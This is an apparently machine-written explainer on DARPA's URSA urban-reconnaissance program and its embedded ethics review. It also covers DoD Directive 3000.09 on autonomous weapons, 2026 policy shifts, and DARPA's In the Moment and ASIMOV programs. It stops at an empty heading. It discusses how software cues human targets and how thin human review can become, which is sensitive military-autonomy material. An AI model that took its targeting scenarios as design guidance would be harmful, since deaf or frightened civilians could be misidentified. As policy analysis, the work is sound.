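# DARPA's URSA Ethics Review and Its Legacy for the Governance of Military Autonomy

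## How the ethics review inside URSA worked

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a US military research program that ran from 2018 until about 2022. It aimed to build drones, ground robots, fixed sensors and software that could help soldiers in a city tell people who meant to attack them from people who did not. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research but does not field systems itself, funded the program. People who study the governance of military AI remember URSA mainly for its ethics review, in which DARPA brought in lawyers, philosophers and other advisers before any company had a contract to build the system.

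DARPA calls such work ELSI, for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology. URSA's advisers preferred the phrase "legal, moral and ethical". Here, "embedded review" means advice on these issues that a research program receives while its engineers are still designing, as distinct from official approval of a finished system.

### What the system was for

Soldiers look for threats in a city largely by patrolling on foot. According to DARPA's *URSA*, the agency's page on the program, these patrols take many people and a lot of time, and put those people at serious risk. Under URSA, ground troops would supervise autonomous systems that found and positively identified hostile forces before any patrol came near. Humans would still make the final decision on whether to escalate.

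DARPA's May 2018 call for proposals included a scenario, which Route Fifty reprinted in *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior*. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an intersection toward the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone delivers a warning by loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. URSA later spots someone leaving by a door at the far end and confirms it is the same person. A second drone sees the person heading for a restricted area again, releases a flash-bang at a safe distance to get the person's attention, and gives a sterner warning. A third flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot. The person's gait and direction do not change. URSA then alerts the human supervisor and summarizes its observations, warnings and the person's responses.

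The probing was the unusual part. DARPA explained it in an October 2020 call for related research. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals* summarized the explanation, which was that city life is too complex, and real threats are too rare, for software to detect threats by watching passively. Suppose, for example, that 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 are hostile, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the hostile people and about 500 of the others, so only about one flagged person in fifty would be a threat.

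*Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) stated that URSA was not a weapons system. Daniels and Williams, who both worked on the ethics review, were right in that URSA produced information, but the people who received it would be carrying rifles. Army Lt. Col. Philip Root, who managed the program, conceded in an FCW interview, *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, that one could see URSA as a way of finding targets. He disliked that view and preferred to talk about giving noncombatants a chance to get out of the way. Either way, URSA could wrongly flag a deaf pedestrian, and troops could then shoot that person.

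### Where the practice came from

The idea of such a review was several years old. In 2014 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a report on how agencies that fund military research should handle ELSI. DARPA paid for the report, as an InsideSources commentary noted at the time, and the agency's deputy director, Steven Walker, took part in a two-day workshop on putting the report into practice.

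In its closing chapter, *Findings and Recommendations*, the National Academies committee advised agencies to screen every proposed project, including classified ones, starting from the applicant's own answer to a question about ethical issues. Projects that raised concerns would get a closer review, perhaps by a panel that could call in outside experts and recommend against funding. The agency would keep monitoring projects after funding them, because the committee thought it very hard to tell at the start which issues would matter. It would also engage with the public as needed and periodically check that its own procedures had not become too bureaucratic. If a project fared badly in review, managers could drop it, slow it down, modify it, or continue it while funding research into the possible harm.

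DARPA's biologists tried something similar before URSA existed. DARPA (2017) announced the teams for Safe Genes in July 2017. The program aimed to control and reverse genome editing, including gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. The program's manager, Renee Wegrzyn, promised to learn what worried people and to direct the research accordingly. According to DARPA's *Safe Genes*, independent ELSI experts advised the program. One funded team working on mosquitoes wrote a code of ethics for gene drive research, *CRISPR CODE*, as part of its project.

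Root told a reporter in March 2019 that "it's the first time we've considered this program approach" (Defense One, *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*). This was wrong for DARPA as a whole. Safe Genes had begun twenty months earlier, and DARPA's podcast episode *Integrating ELSI* (2024) later presented the two programs as examples of the same practice. The remark holds up better if read more narrowly, since URSA belonged to the Tactical Technology Office and Root was contrasting it with programs that took up ethics at the end, if at all. Root may also have been referring to how early the ethics work began, since DARPA's descriptions of Safe Genes do not say whether its ethics experts started before its contractors did.

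URSA did less than Safe Genes to involve stakeholders. The gene-editing teams had to work out how to bring them into decisions about using the technology. Root, Daniels and Williams mention lawyers, scholars and military experts, but nobody who might represent the residents of a city that URSA's drones would patrol.

### Who sat on the review, and who decided

Daniels and Williams worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, where Williams led a project on the legal, moral and ethical aspects of AI and autonomy. They describe a group of academics, philosophers, lawyers, military experts and analysts. Root described a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics that met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. These were probably the same people, or an outside panel supported by IDA staff, but neither Root nor Daniels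 and Williams explain the connection.

The one outside adviser known by name is Paul Scharre, who directed the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He told Defense One he was surprised that DARPA had picked URSA for an ethics review, because autonomy under human supervision did not seem to him to raise many hard ethical questions. He thought it did matter how the machine presented information to people. He was comfortable with automation that reports facts and less so with automation that makes judgments, such as whether someone is a combatant. This concern is more serious for URSA than Scharre's mild tone suggests, because DARPA wanted the system to identify hostile intent, which is a judgment rather than a fact like "this person walked past two warnings".

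Root said that the advisers met and wrote down the ethical problems before DARPA had signed contracts with any of the companies and universities that would do the research. FCW dates those contracts to December 2018 and January 2019. It is less clear whether the advisers also started before the May 2018 call for proposals; Daniels and Williams say only that the analysis ran from the system's "inception". That call already contained the basic concept of drones that approach strangers, warn them and test their reactions, so advisers who arrived afterward could still influence how URSA did this but would have had little say in whether DARPA should try it.

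The panel's role was advisory, and no public account mentions a veto over a design, a test or a contract. DARPA's program managers have unusual freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a flat organization that trusts its managers, who serve limited terms, to take risks on new ideas. So Root, under DARPA's leadership, could choose which advice to follow. DARPA also funded the IDA work, and the 2014 committee had warned that outside advisers, though freer than employees, may hold back harsh criticism if they fear losing the job. Some of the analysis also went to URSA's builders. Kitware, a software company that supplied URSA's video recognition, wrote that it would help analyze the legal, moral and ethical considerations.

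### What the reviewers examined and what they wanted in writing

DARPA does not appear to have released the panel's written guidance, and its podcast notes describe the practice only in general terms. The article by Daniels and Williams is therefore the fullest public account of the method. Much of the article concerns what developers should or could do, so it is better evidence of what the reviewers wanted than of what URSA's engineers did.

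They started from the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions that every DARPA program proposal must answer, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The questions include what the system is meant to do, stated without jargon, what the limits of current practice are, and what the risks are. Daniels and Williams call a system "explainable" if its developers can answer such questions about its use in the field and about the legal and ethical risks of each technology it depends on. Explainability in this sense differs from tracing why a neural network produced a given output.

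Next, the team does a mission walkthrough. It goes through an operation step by step, using a process map if that helps, and marks where control passes between machine and operator, where the system makes decisions, and which choices about screens and other components could introduce bias. DARPA's scenario of the person near the base shows what this might reveal. The software decides that the person who left the building is the one who entered it. If it is wrong, it attributes the first person's ignored warnings to a stranger. The supervisor then receives a summary, and its wording may determine their judgment before they look at any video. In DARPA's account, the flash-bang also goes off before the supervisor is alerted. Root later said that the autonomy would never do such things on its own and that human involvement would increase with suspicion, so a team doing the walkthrough has to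 specify which of the two accounts its design follows.

The findings go into what Daniels and Williams call ethical documentation, a record only of legal, moral and ethical concerns. Developers would list in plain language the system's critical dependencies, its possible points of failure and the gaps in the research behind it. Daniels and Williams compare this to the "risk burn-down" records that developers already keep for technical problems. They also ask for consistent names, since subcontractors often use different names for the same component and an assessor can lose track of what each component does.

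Daniels and Williams note a lack of research on how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior from images, a task close to URSA's main purpose. Root admitted that there was also hardly any data on how people react when a drone confronts them. On bias, Daniels and Williams warn that descriptions of operating environments often rely on soldiers' recollections of combat, and that data sets capturing the subtleties of a particular place mostly do not exist. Because the machine and its operator can also bias each other, Daniels and Williams want assessors to examine outputs and human inputs as well as training data.

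The whole process would repeat as prototypes changed. Daniels and Williams accept that this requires staff and paperwork from developers, but they argue that an ethical problem is a greater burden when it surfaces late and blocks deployment. They also argue that early records would help with later compliance reviews, such as those under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

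### Fifteen seconds at a checkpoint

The clearest example of a legal duty becoming an engineering requirement is the need to give operators enough time to decide. Daniels and Williams start from the rule in international humanitarian law that forces must distinguish combatants from civilians and treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that is unsure about someone would therefore have to check with a human operator before acting in a way that might cause that person disproportionate harm, and designers have to leave the operator enough time for a meaningful check.

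Root's example shows how little time there can be. A van drives at a checkpoint at 55 mph, and soldiers have 15 seconds from first seeing it to the moment it could explode. At that speed the van covers 24.6 meters a second, so the whole episode takes place within about 370 meters. Sensing, machine inference, human checking and any action all have to fit:

*t*(sense) + *t*(infer) + *t*(check) + *t*(act) ≤ 15 seconds

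Here is one possible split, with invented durations:

| Stage | Seconds | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Track the van and see whether it obeys a stop sign | 5 | 246 m |
| Software weighs the evidence and alerts the operator | 1 | 221 m |
| Operator looks and decides | 5 | 98 m |
| Soldiers fire a flare or act otherwise | 4 | 0 m |

The engineers might want a second probe, which takes three seconds, to be surer about the driver. If that time is taken from the operator's review, the operator has two seconds left, too little to do more than approve the machine's conclusion. The software's accuracy might improve while the human check became a formality. A legal reviewer can turn this concern into a specification that sets a minimum review time, a maximum delay for the software, and a requirement that the display be readable at a glance. A sensor that picks up the van 500 meters farther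 out would also help by adding about 20 seconds, which is a good argument for sending machines ahead of a patrol.

However long the software waits, it still has to interpret a driver's failure to stop. Root gave conflicting answers. After a patrol had given noncombatants every chance to leave, Root said, "anyone left would then have hostile intent." Moments later, Root said that a person who stayed outside might have a very good reason and need not be hostile; the person might be deaf, or the street noisy. The rule that Daniels and Williams cite requires the second answer. A lack of response leaves a person's status unknown, so the software needs an "uncertain" category and must not reclassify someone as hostile just because time has run out. Engineers also need a threshold, and Root said the performers "just want a number", but the rule does not specify how much evidence is enough to overcome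 the presumption.

### What happened after the first phase

FCW named four companies in the first phase (Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Co., SRI International and Soar Technology), with contracts totaling $22.6 million. Root expected the phase to last 18 months and about two performers to continue. Kitware, a subcontractor to Soar Technology, later wrote that three teams had taken part and that DARPA had kept only the team Kitware was on. Neither source explains the difference, though one company may have dropped out.

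The remaining team planned field tests from 2020 through the spring of 2022. Ravenswood Solutions, which helped run URSA trials, supplied 150 role players to act as hostiles and non-hostiles and react to the system's probes. It also surveyed them about their encounters with the system. In trials like these, testers know whether each person is playing a hostile, which they would not know about people on a real street. But an actor who has agreed to meet a drone may react differently from a frightened resident.

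That worried Root, who had said in 2019 that URSA might end up "terrorizing the population" and could make things worse. In the October 2020 call, DARPA offered up to $1 million per award for a library of drone actions that would help sort threats from non-threats without raising tensions. The actions would be tested in URSA's own testbed. DARPA would score the whole system by how much more accurate it was than an unaided person who only watched, counting both threats caught and innocent people correctly cleared. DARPA does not appear to have published those scores, and by 2024 it was describing URSA in the past tense.

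## Where URSA stood under the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and AI

Daniels and Williams argued that an early ethics record would help a program through later compliance reviews, and gave Directive 3000.09 as an example. The US Department of Defense (DoD) issued that directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. The directive, with administrative edits from 2017, was in force throughout URSA. In January 2023, after URSA had ended, DoD replaced it with a longer text, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

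### What the directive requires

The policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that a person watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, because it does not need that person's approval to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find and track potential targets, rank them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition.

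Both kinds of weapon must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, since the directive provides a way to authorize weapons that fire without that approval. A commander might exercise judgment earlier, for example by deciding to switch on a missile defense system for a set time in a set area. A flexible standard makes sense for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and an armed drone, but it gives engineers no minimum time for human review to design for.

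Most autonomous weapons need approval from top officials twice, once before "formal development" and again before fielding. Under the 2012 text, both approvals came from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. Since 2023, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs have signed both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs the second.

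At the first approval, officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement as intended. They also check that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look for proof that the weapon performed in realistic tests, that operators have training and controls they understand, and that lawyers have finished a full review.

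The two versions differ in several ways that matter for a system like URSA:

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed platforms | Outside the directive if unmanned | Outside the directive, crewed or not |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No senior review | No senior review, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous weapons for local defense | No senior review if they protect crewed sites or platforms and do not select humans as targets | No senior review if they engage "materiel" (equipment); also covers defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
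| Start of formal development | Undefined | Milestone B for major programs; after the preliminary design review for others |
| Waiver for urgent need | The three signing officials may request one, but it cannot cover legal review | Any one of four officials may request one; a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |
| AI Ethical Principles | Absent | Binding on AI in these weapons |

In both versions, the deputy secretary of defense decides on waivers. Both exempt autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A weapon that does not need senior review must still go through testing and legal review, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Under the 2023 version, acquisition guidance must also require programs to document why a weapon is exempt.

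### URSA's output in three different systems

DARPA's scenario of the person who keeps approaching a base despite warnings from drones can illustrate these boundaries. Suppose URSA's software has concluded that the person is probably hostile.

In the simplest case, the drones and sensors carry no weapons, and the software sends its conclusion to a patrol. Directive 3000.09 excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms, so URSA needed no senior approval and was exempt from the directive's rules on testing and controls, even though the patrol might shoot someone because of what the software reported.

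The flash-bang in DARPA's scenario makes even this case less certain. The directive covers non-lethal force, and it exempts non-lethal autonomous weapons only when they use non-kinetic force against equipment. A drone that decides on its own to set off a flash-bang near a person could therefore be an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. DARPA could reply that a flash-bang at a safe distance is a warning, not a use of force. It could also avoid the question by having an operator make the decision, as Root said would happen. So the discrepancy between DARPA's scenario and Root's assurances mattered legally as well as ethically. There seems to be no public record of whether URSA's advisers raised this point.

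Suppose the same software were connected to a remotely operated gun, so that the screen marked a person as probably hostile and a soldier selected the person and fired. This would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because both versions of the directive expressly allow software to cue potential targets to an operator. It would need no senior review, even if the soldier had two seconds to look and nearly always accepted the software's suggestion. The directive requires a readable display but sets no minimum decision time or amount of evidence.

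*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would fit URSA well, because URSA's conclusion could decide whom the soldier shoots. But the approach would be hard to limit, since radar and ordinary surveillance software also help soldiers choose targets.

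The definitions are also a little unsettled. In the 2012 text, "target selection" meant determining that a target "is to be engaged". In the 2023 text, it means identifying a target "for engagement", which is closer to what URSA's software would do. The soldier's gun still counts as semi-autonomous because the rules expressly permit cueing. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the definitions need an update. The definition of target selection would be a good place to start.

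In the last case, the software controls the gun directly and fires at anyone who keeps coming after three warnings. This is an autonomous weapon, and it needs senior approval before formal development. Having a supervisor who can stop it does not remove that requirement, because the local defense exemption does not cover weapons that target people. The weapon is still autonomous even though a commander wrote the three-warnings rule, because the 2023 definitions do not count a general class of targets, such as "anyone who ignores three warnings", as a group that an operator has selected.

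Root's example of a van speeding toward a checkpoint is harder to classify. A supervised gun that stops such vehicles would be defending against a time-critical attack, and a van is equipment, but it also has a driver. The 2012 text ruled out "selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 text refers only to materiel targets. Neither addresses a vehicle with someone inside, so a program office that wanted to avoid senior review could argue that its weapon targets the van.

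A software update might be enough to turn the soldier's gun into the automatic one. The 2023 text generally requires both approvals for an existing weapon that is modified to become autonomous, and for a weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

Even for the automatic gun, the first approval comes late for a research agency. Milestone B is the decision that moves a major program from maturing its technology to engineering a product. Smaller programs reach the same point after a preliminary design review. By then, researchers have already chosen which behavior counts as suspicious, how a drone tests a person's reactions and what the operator sees. Advisers who arrive earlier can question those choices while they are still easy to change. They can also examine the unarmed system and the soldier's gun, which the senior officials would never have to review.

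### The AI principles came after the review

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to DoD, proposed a set of principles for military AI. DoD adopted five on February 21, 2020:

- **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
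- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences.

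URSA's advisers had started work by January 2019, so they were not applying these principles, but they addressed many of the same issues, including bias, documentation and human control. Daniels and Williams published their article in 2020, after the board's proposal, which may have influenced some of their vocabulary.

Unlike the directive, the principles apply to DoD's AI generally and not only to weapons, so they covered URSA's field trials from February 2020. But they did not require specific officials to sign off, and they are vague on the difficult questions URSA raised. The "equitable" principle does not specify how often software may mistake a deaf pedestrian for an attacker, and the "responsible" principle leaves open whether software should judge hostile intent at all.

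In a 2023 directive, DoD tied the principles to weapons approval. Officials must verify at the first senior review that plans exist to follow the principles, and at the second they must verify that the use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with them. The directive also assigns two offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which suggests that DoD still lacked satisfactory ones three years after adopting the principles. DARPA later took up the measurement problem in its ASIMOV program.

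### Would URSA's records have made approval easier?

Suppose that a military service had taken URSA's software, built the automatic gun around it and submitted the design for its first senior review under the 2023 text. The officials would have to verify seven things. The kind of ethics file that Daniels and Williams describe would help with four of them:

- **Human judgment:** the mission walkthrough would show where control passes between the machine and the operator.
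- **Risks to people who are not targets:** the list of possible failures would include problems such as confusing one person with another.
- **The AI principles:** notes on bias and gaps in the data would support the plans for following them.
- **The preliminary legal review:** the lawyers would have a record of which legal questions came up and how the designers answered them.

The file would help less with the other three checks, which depend on the gun as well as on the software that identifies targets. Officials must check that the weapon finishes its engagements within the intended time and area, that its safety features and cybersecurity limit failures, and that there are adequate test plans.

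The 2012 list had five items. It did not mention the AI principles or require a separate check on risks to people who are not targets, so a developer who had prepared only for that list would have had more to do under the 2023 one. URSA's advisers began with the law of war and the mission, so the work they describe would have suited the 2023 list better than the 2012 list, which was in force at the time.

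All this makes the claim plausible, but URSA did not test it. The program was officially not building a weapon, and no successor is publicly known to have gone through senior review. A test would compare approval times and the amount of redesign required for similar weapons developed with and without early advice. DoD has not published the data needed for that comparison.

Good records could also make approval harder. If an ethics file had recorded the lack of data on how people react to drones that confront them, an under secretary would have had a good reason to withhold approval until someone collected the data. That would be a success for the review, even if the program manager saw it as a delay.

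Since 2023, military services and defense agencies have also been able to get early official advice from DoD's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to find. The group's members know the approval process well because they also support the officials who sign the approvals. But they must all be federal employees or active-duty service members, so the group cannot include outside philosophers and scholars like those who advised URSA. Programs also have to request the advice, and managers who think they are building a sensor rather than a weapon have little reason to do so.

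### What DoD discloses about its reviews

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticized the directive as an inadequate substitute for binding law. The directive's text partly supports this criticism, since it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright, and DoD can waive the senior review or rewrite the policy.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a DoD spokesperson said in September 2023 that the process ensures any autonomous weapons the department needs are safe and lawful. The spokesperson added that DoD was always evaluating potential systems to see which reviews they required. The reviews require approval from named officials, and a refusal would stop a weapon unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver. But the spokesperson would not discuss the review of any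 particular weapon.

DoD was still "largely unforthcoming" about such reviews in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The public therefore cannot tell how many weapons DoD has reviewed, rejected or sent back for changes.

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

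The waiver rule also applies to "any successor directive", so DoD cannot avoid it by issuing a new version under another number. But if a new directive exempted more weapons from senior review, DoD would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

A new directive became likely in 2026. In January, DoD (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) adopted an AI strategy that requires vendors to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the strategy implied that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, President Trump told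 federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed DoD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes.

If vendors cannot restrict how the military uses their models, limits on autonomous weapons must come from law and DoD policy. Directive 3000.09 would then matter more than it did when suppliers could also set limits.

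On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. But the memorandum leaves much open on autonomous weapons and does not mention senior review. The new directive has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. DoD could cite the first goal to shorten the approval process, or the second to add more tests to it.

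Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether DoD had analyzed how the changes might increase the risks to US troops, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that a host country might restrict US bases or overflights after an accident that harmed civilians, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

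The new directive was due by September 3. No public report of its release appears to have been made by December 5, so its contents are unknown and the 2023 text seems to be the latest published version.

The five principles appear to remain in effect for now, since the 2023 text includes them in full and there is no sign that DoD has withdrawn them. NSPM-11 does not mention them. It rescinds the Biden-era National Security Memorandum-25 and "associated guidance", but DoD adopted the principles in 2020, during Trump's first term. Their future is less secure, because NSPM-11 also orders DoD to bring all its relevant policies into line with it.

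Some of the principles have close counterparts in the new memorandum. "Reliable" appears under the same name, "governable" resembles "controllable", and commanders remain accountable under the memorandum. "Equitable" has a weaker counterpart, a ban on AI that embeds "ideological bias", which would not obviously cover software that misreads the behavior of people from an unfamiliar culture. "Traceable" has no clear counterpart, which might be the biggest loss for a system like URSA, because its advisers wanted records that an assessor could check.

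Congress may put some limits into law. A Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the 2027 defense bill, the Arms Control Association reported in July. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill would still have to become law, but DoD could not rewrite a statute as it can the directive.

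DoD is preparing to buy and use many more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a new headquarters for drones and robots should begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 text, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies submit weapons for senior review, while other combatant commands appear mainly as users. If the new command develops its own weapons, DoD will need to decide who submits them for review.

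## How DARPA used ethics advisers after URSA, and what ASIMOV measures

A few months after DoD reissued Directive 3000.09, DARPA began looking for ways to bring ethics advice into more of its programs. DARPA's *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), a request for information issued on May 12, sought short papers from universities, research centers and companies. It listed eight topics, including how to share a new technology's benefits and burdens fairly and whether an ELSI process built for one field would work in another. DARPA intended to use the answers to help plan a possible workshop.

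At about the same time, DARPA's *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications* (2023) advertised a one-year trial post for a scholar who would advise on programs while they were taking shape. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, held it in 2024. The notice for her successor, published under the same title (2024), mentioned "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator" as colleagues, so the scholar was no longer working alone. But DARPA starts about 50 programs a year, so one scholar would have about a week for each new program, and less if they also advised on existing ones.

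The practice was still informal in April 2024. According to DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode, a deputy office director would discuss "what it would mean" to adopt ELSI more formally across the agency. That July, DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, described an aim beyond better design. She wanted programs to give policymakers enough information that they would not have to either accept a technology whole or ban it, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024).

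It is hard to say how much of this came from URSA. DARPA featured URSA in its *Integrating ELSI* podcast episode, so it clearly regarded the program as a precedent. Crootof may be a more personal link. The University of Richmond School of Law's page *Rebecca Crootof* lists her as a legal and ethical consultant to IDA, which worked on URSA's review, from 2018 to 2024, but does not list the projects she advised.

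It is also unclear how much of the agency-wide effort survives. Crootof held an emeritus title in 2025, and DARPA does not appear to have named a successor or published a rule requiring ELSI advice in every program.

### In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment program has firmer ties to URSA. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), IDA and a University of Maryland laboratory were to supply ELSI experts to advise throughout the research. Kitware and Soar Technology, which had both worked on URSA, also won contracts. Some of the same institutions therefore took part in a similar arrangement, but DARPA's announcement does not mention URSA, and the overlap alone does not show that they reused the URSA panel's guidance.

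DARPA's In the Moment program tries to build software that makes hard decisions the way a particular trusted person would. It began with medical triage, where experts may disagree and there may be no correct answer. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to the software. Researchers measure how someone decides, set the software to match, and calculate an alignment score that shows how closely the software matches the person.

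McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical personnel. Participants trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When choosing between matched software and an unmatched baseline, they delegated to the matched version 85 percent of the time. They could not choose to keep the decision themselves, so this figure does not show how often they would have preferred to.

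Software that matches a medic's decisions can also copy the medic's faults. For example, the researchers measured how far someone favors patients from their own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so an ELSI adviser might want the software to leave this trait out. DARPA could fairly reply that measuring a preference does not mean endorsing it.

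The program was still running in January 2026. DARPA had planned to move on to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity. It also says DARPA wants people to delegate 85 percent of decisions, up from 60 percent. A target like that rewards developers for getting people to delegate more, even when an ethics adviser might want them to delegate less.

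### What ASIMOV set out to build

URSA's engineers wanted a number for how much evidence of hostile intent was enough, but there was none in the law. ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is meant to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it.

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) called for proposals in January 2024. ASIMOV's contractors write tests, build simulated worlds to run them in, and try them on existing software. The program does not build weapons or other autonomous systems, or pay for algorithms to run them. The contractors concentrate on autonomous weapons because DARPA considers lethal ones the hardest ethical case. Their rating scale is modeled on technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate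 how mature a technology is. A weapon might be rated 5 for "responsible" and 8 for "equitable", two of DoD's five AI principles.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Kitware's contract was worth $3.9 million. CoVar's was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. It does not appear to have announced whether it went ahead with the second, but the Kitware team published results in May 2026.

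DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel during operations. Read literally, the definition covers what does guide soldiers, which may differ from what should guide them. DARPA narrows the definition by tying the tests to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". It also makes central the requirement to follow the commander's intent. A soldier's sense that something is wrong with a scene would be hard to enumerate, so it might not count.

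DARPA planned an ELSI group partly to bring in views from outside these military values. The group had four duties:

- help define the test conditions, and judge the simulated scenes from a human point of view
- advise contractors while they develop their benchmarks and try them on existing algorithms
- help contractors break military values down into parts
- review how ethically the algorithms performed in each round of tests

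DARPA promised to review the group's input but did not give it a veto. It also did not plan to set up a formal federal advisory committee, which would generally have to hold open meetings and make its records public. DARPA does not appear to have published the members' names.

URSA's panel advised the designers of one system, while ASIMOV's group helps write tests that other people may later apply to weapons the group has never seen. Test officers could rerun the tests after every software update and use them to compare rival companies' products, which would be hard to do with a panel's written advice. But tests of finished software come late in development, and they don't assess whether the mission itself is acceptable. ASIMOV could still influence design because its tests need "test ports", which let evaluators see a system's intermediate reasoning as well as its final decision. Developers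 who expect their systems to be tested would have to make that information available.

DARPA also set targets for the tests themselves. "Coverage", the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess, was to rise from 80 percent in the first phase to 95 percent in the second. "Repeatability" was to rise from 68 to 95 percent. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same scores to 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios has 60 percent repeatability. By that calculation, a benchmark that was consistently wrong could have high repeatability. DARPA's definition does call for the "correct" level, but there are no established correct answers for how ethical a drone is, so the ELSI group's review of each round is more important than one would expect of an advisory group.

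### How REBAR calculates a score

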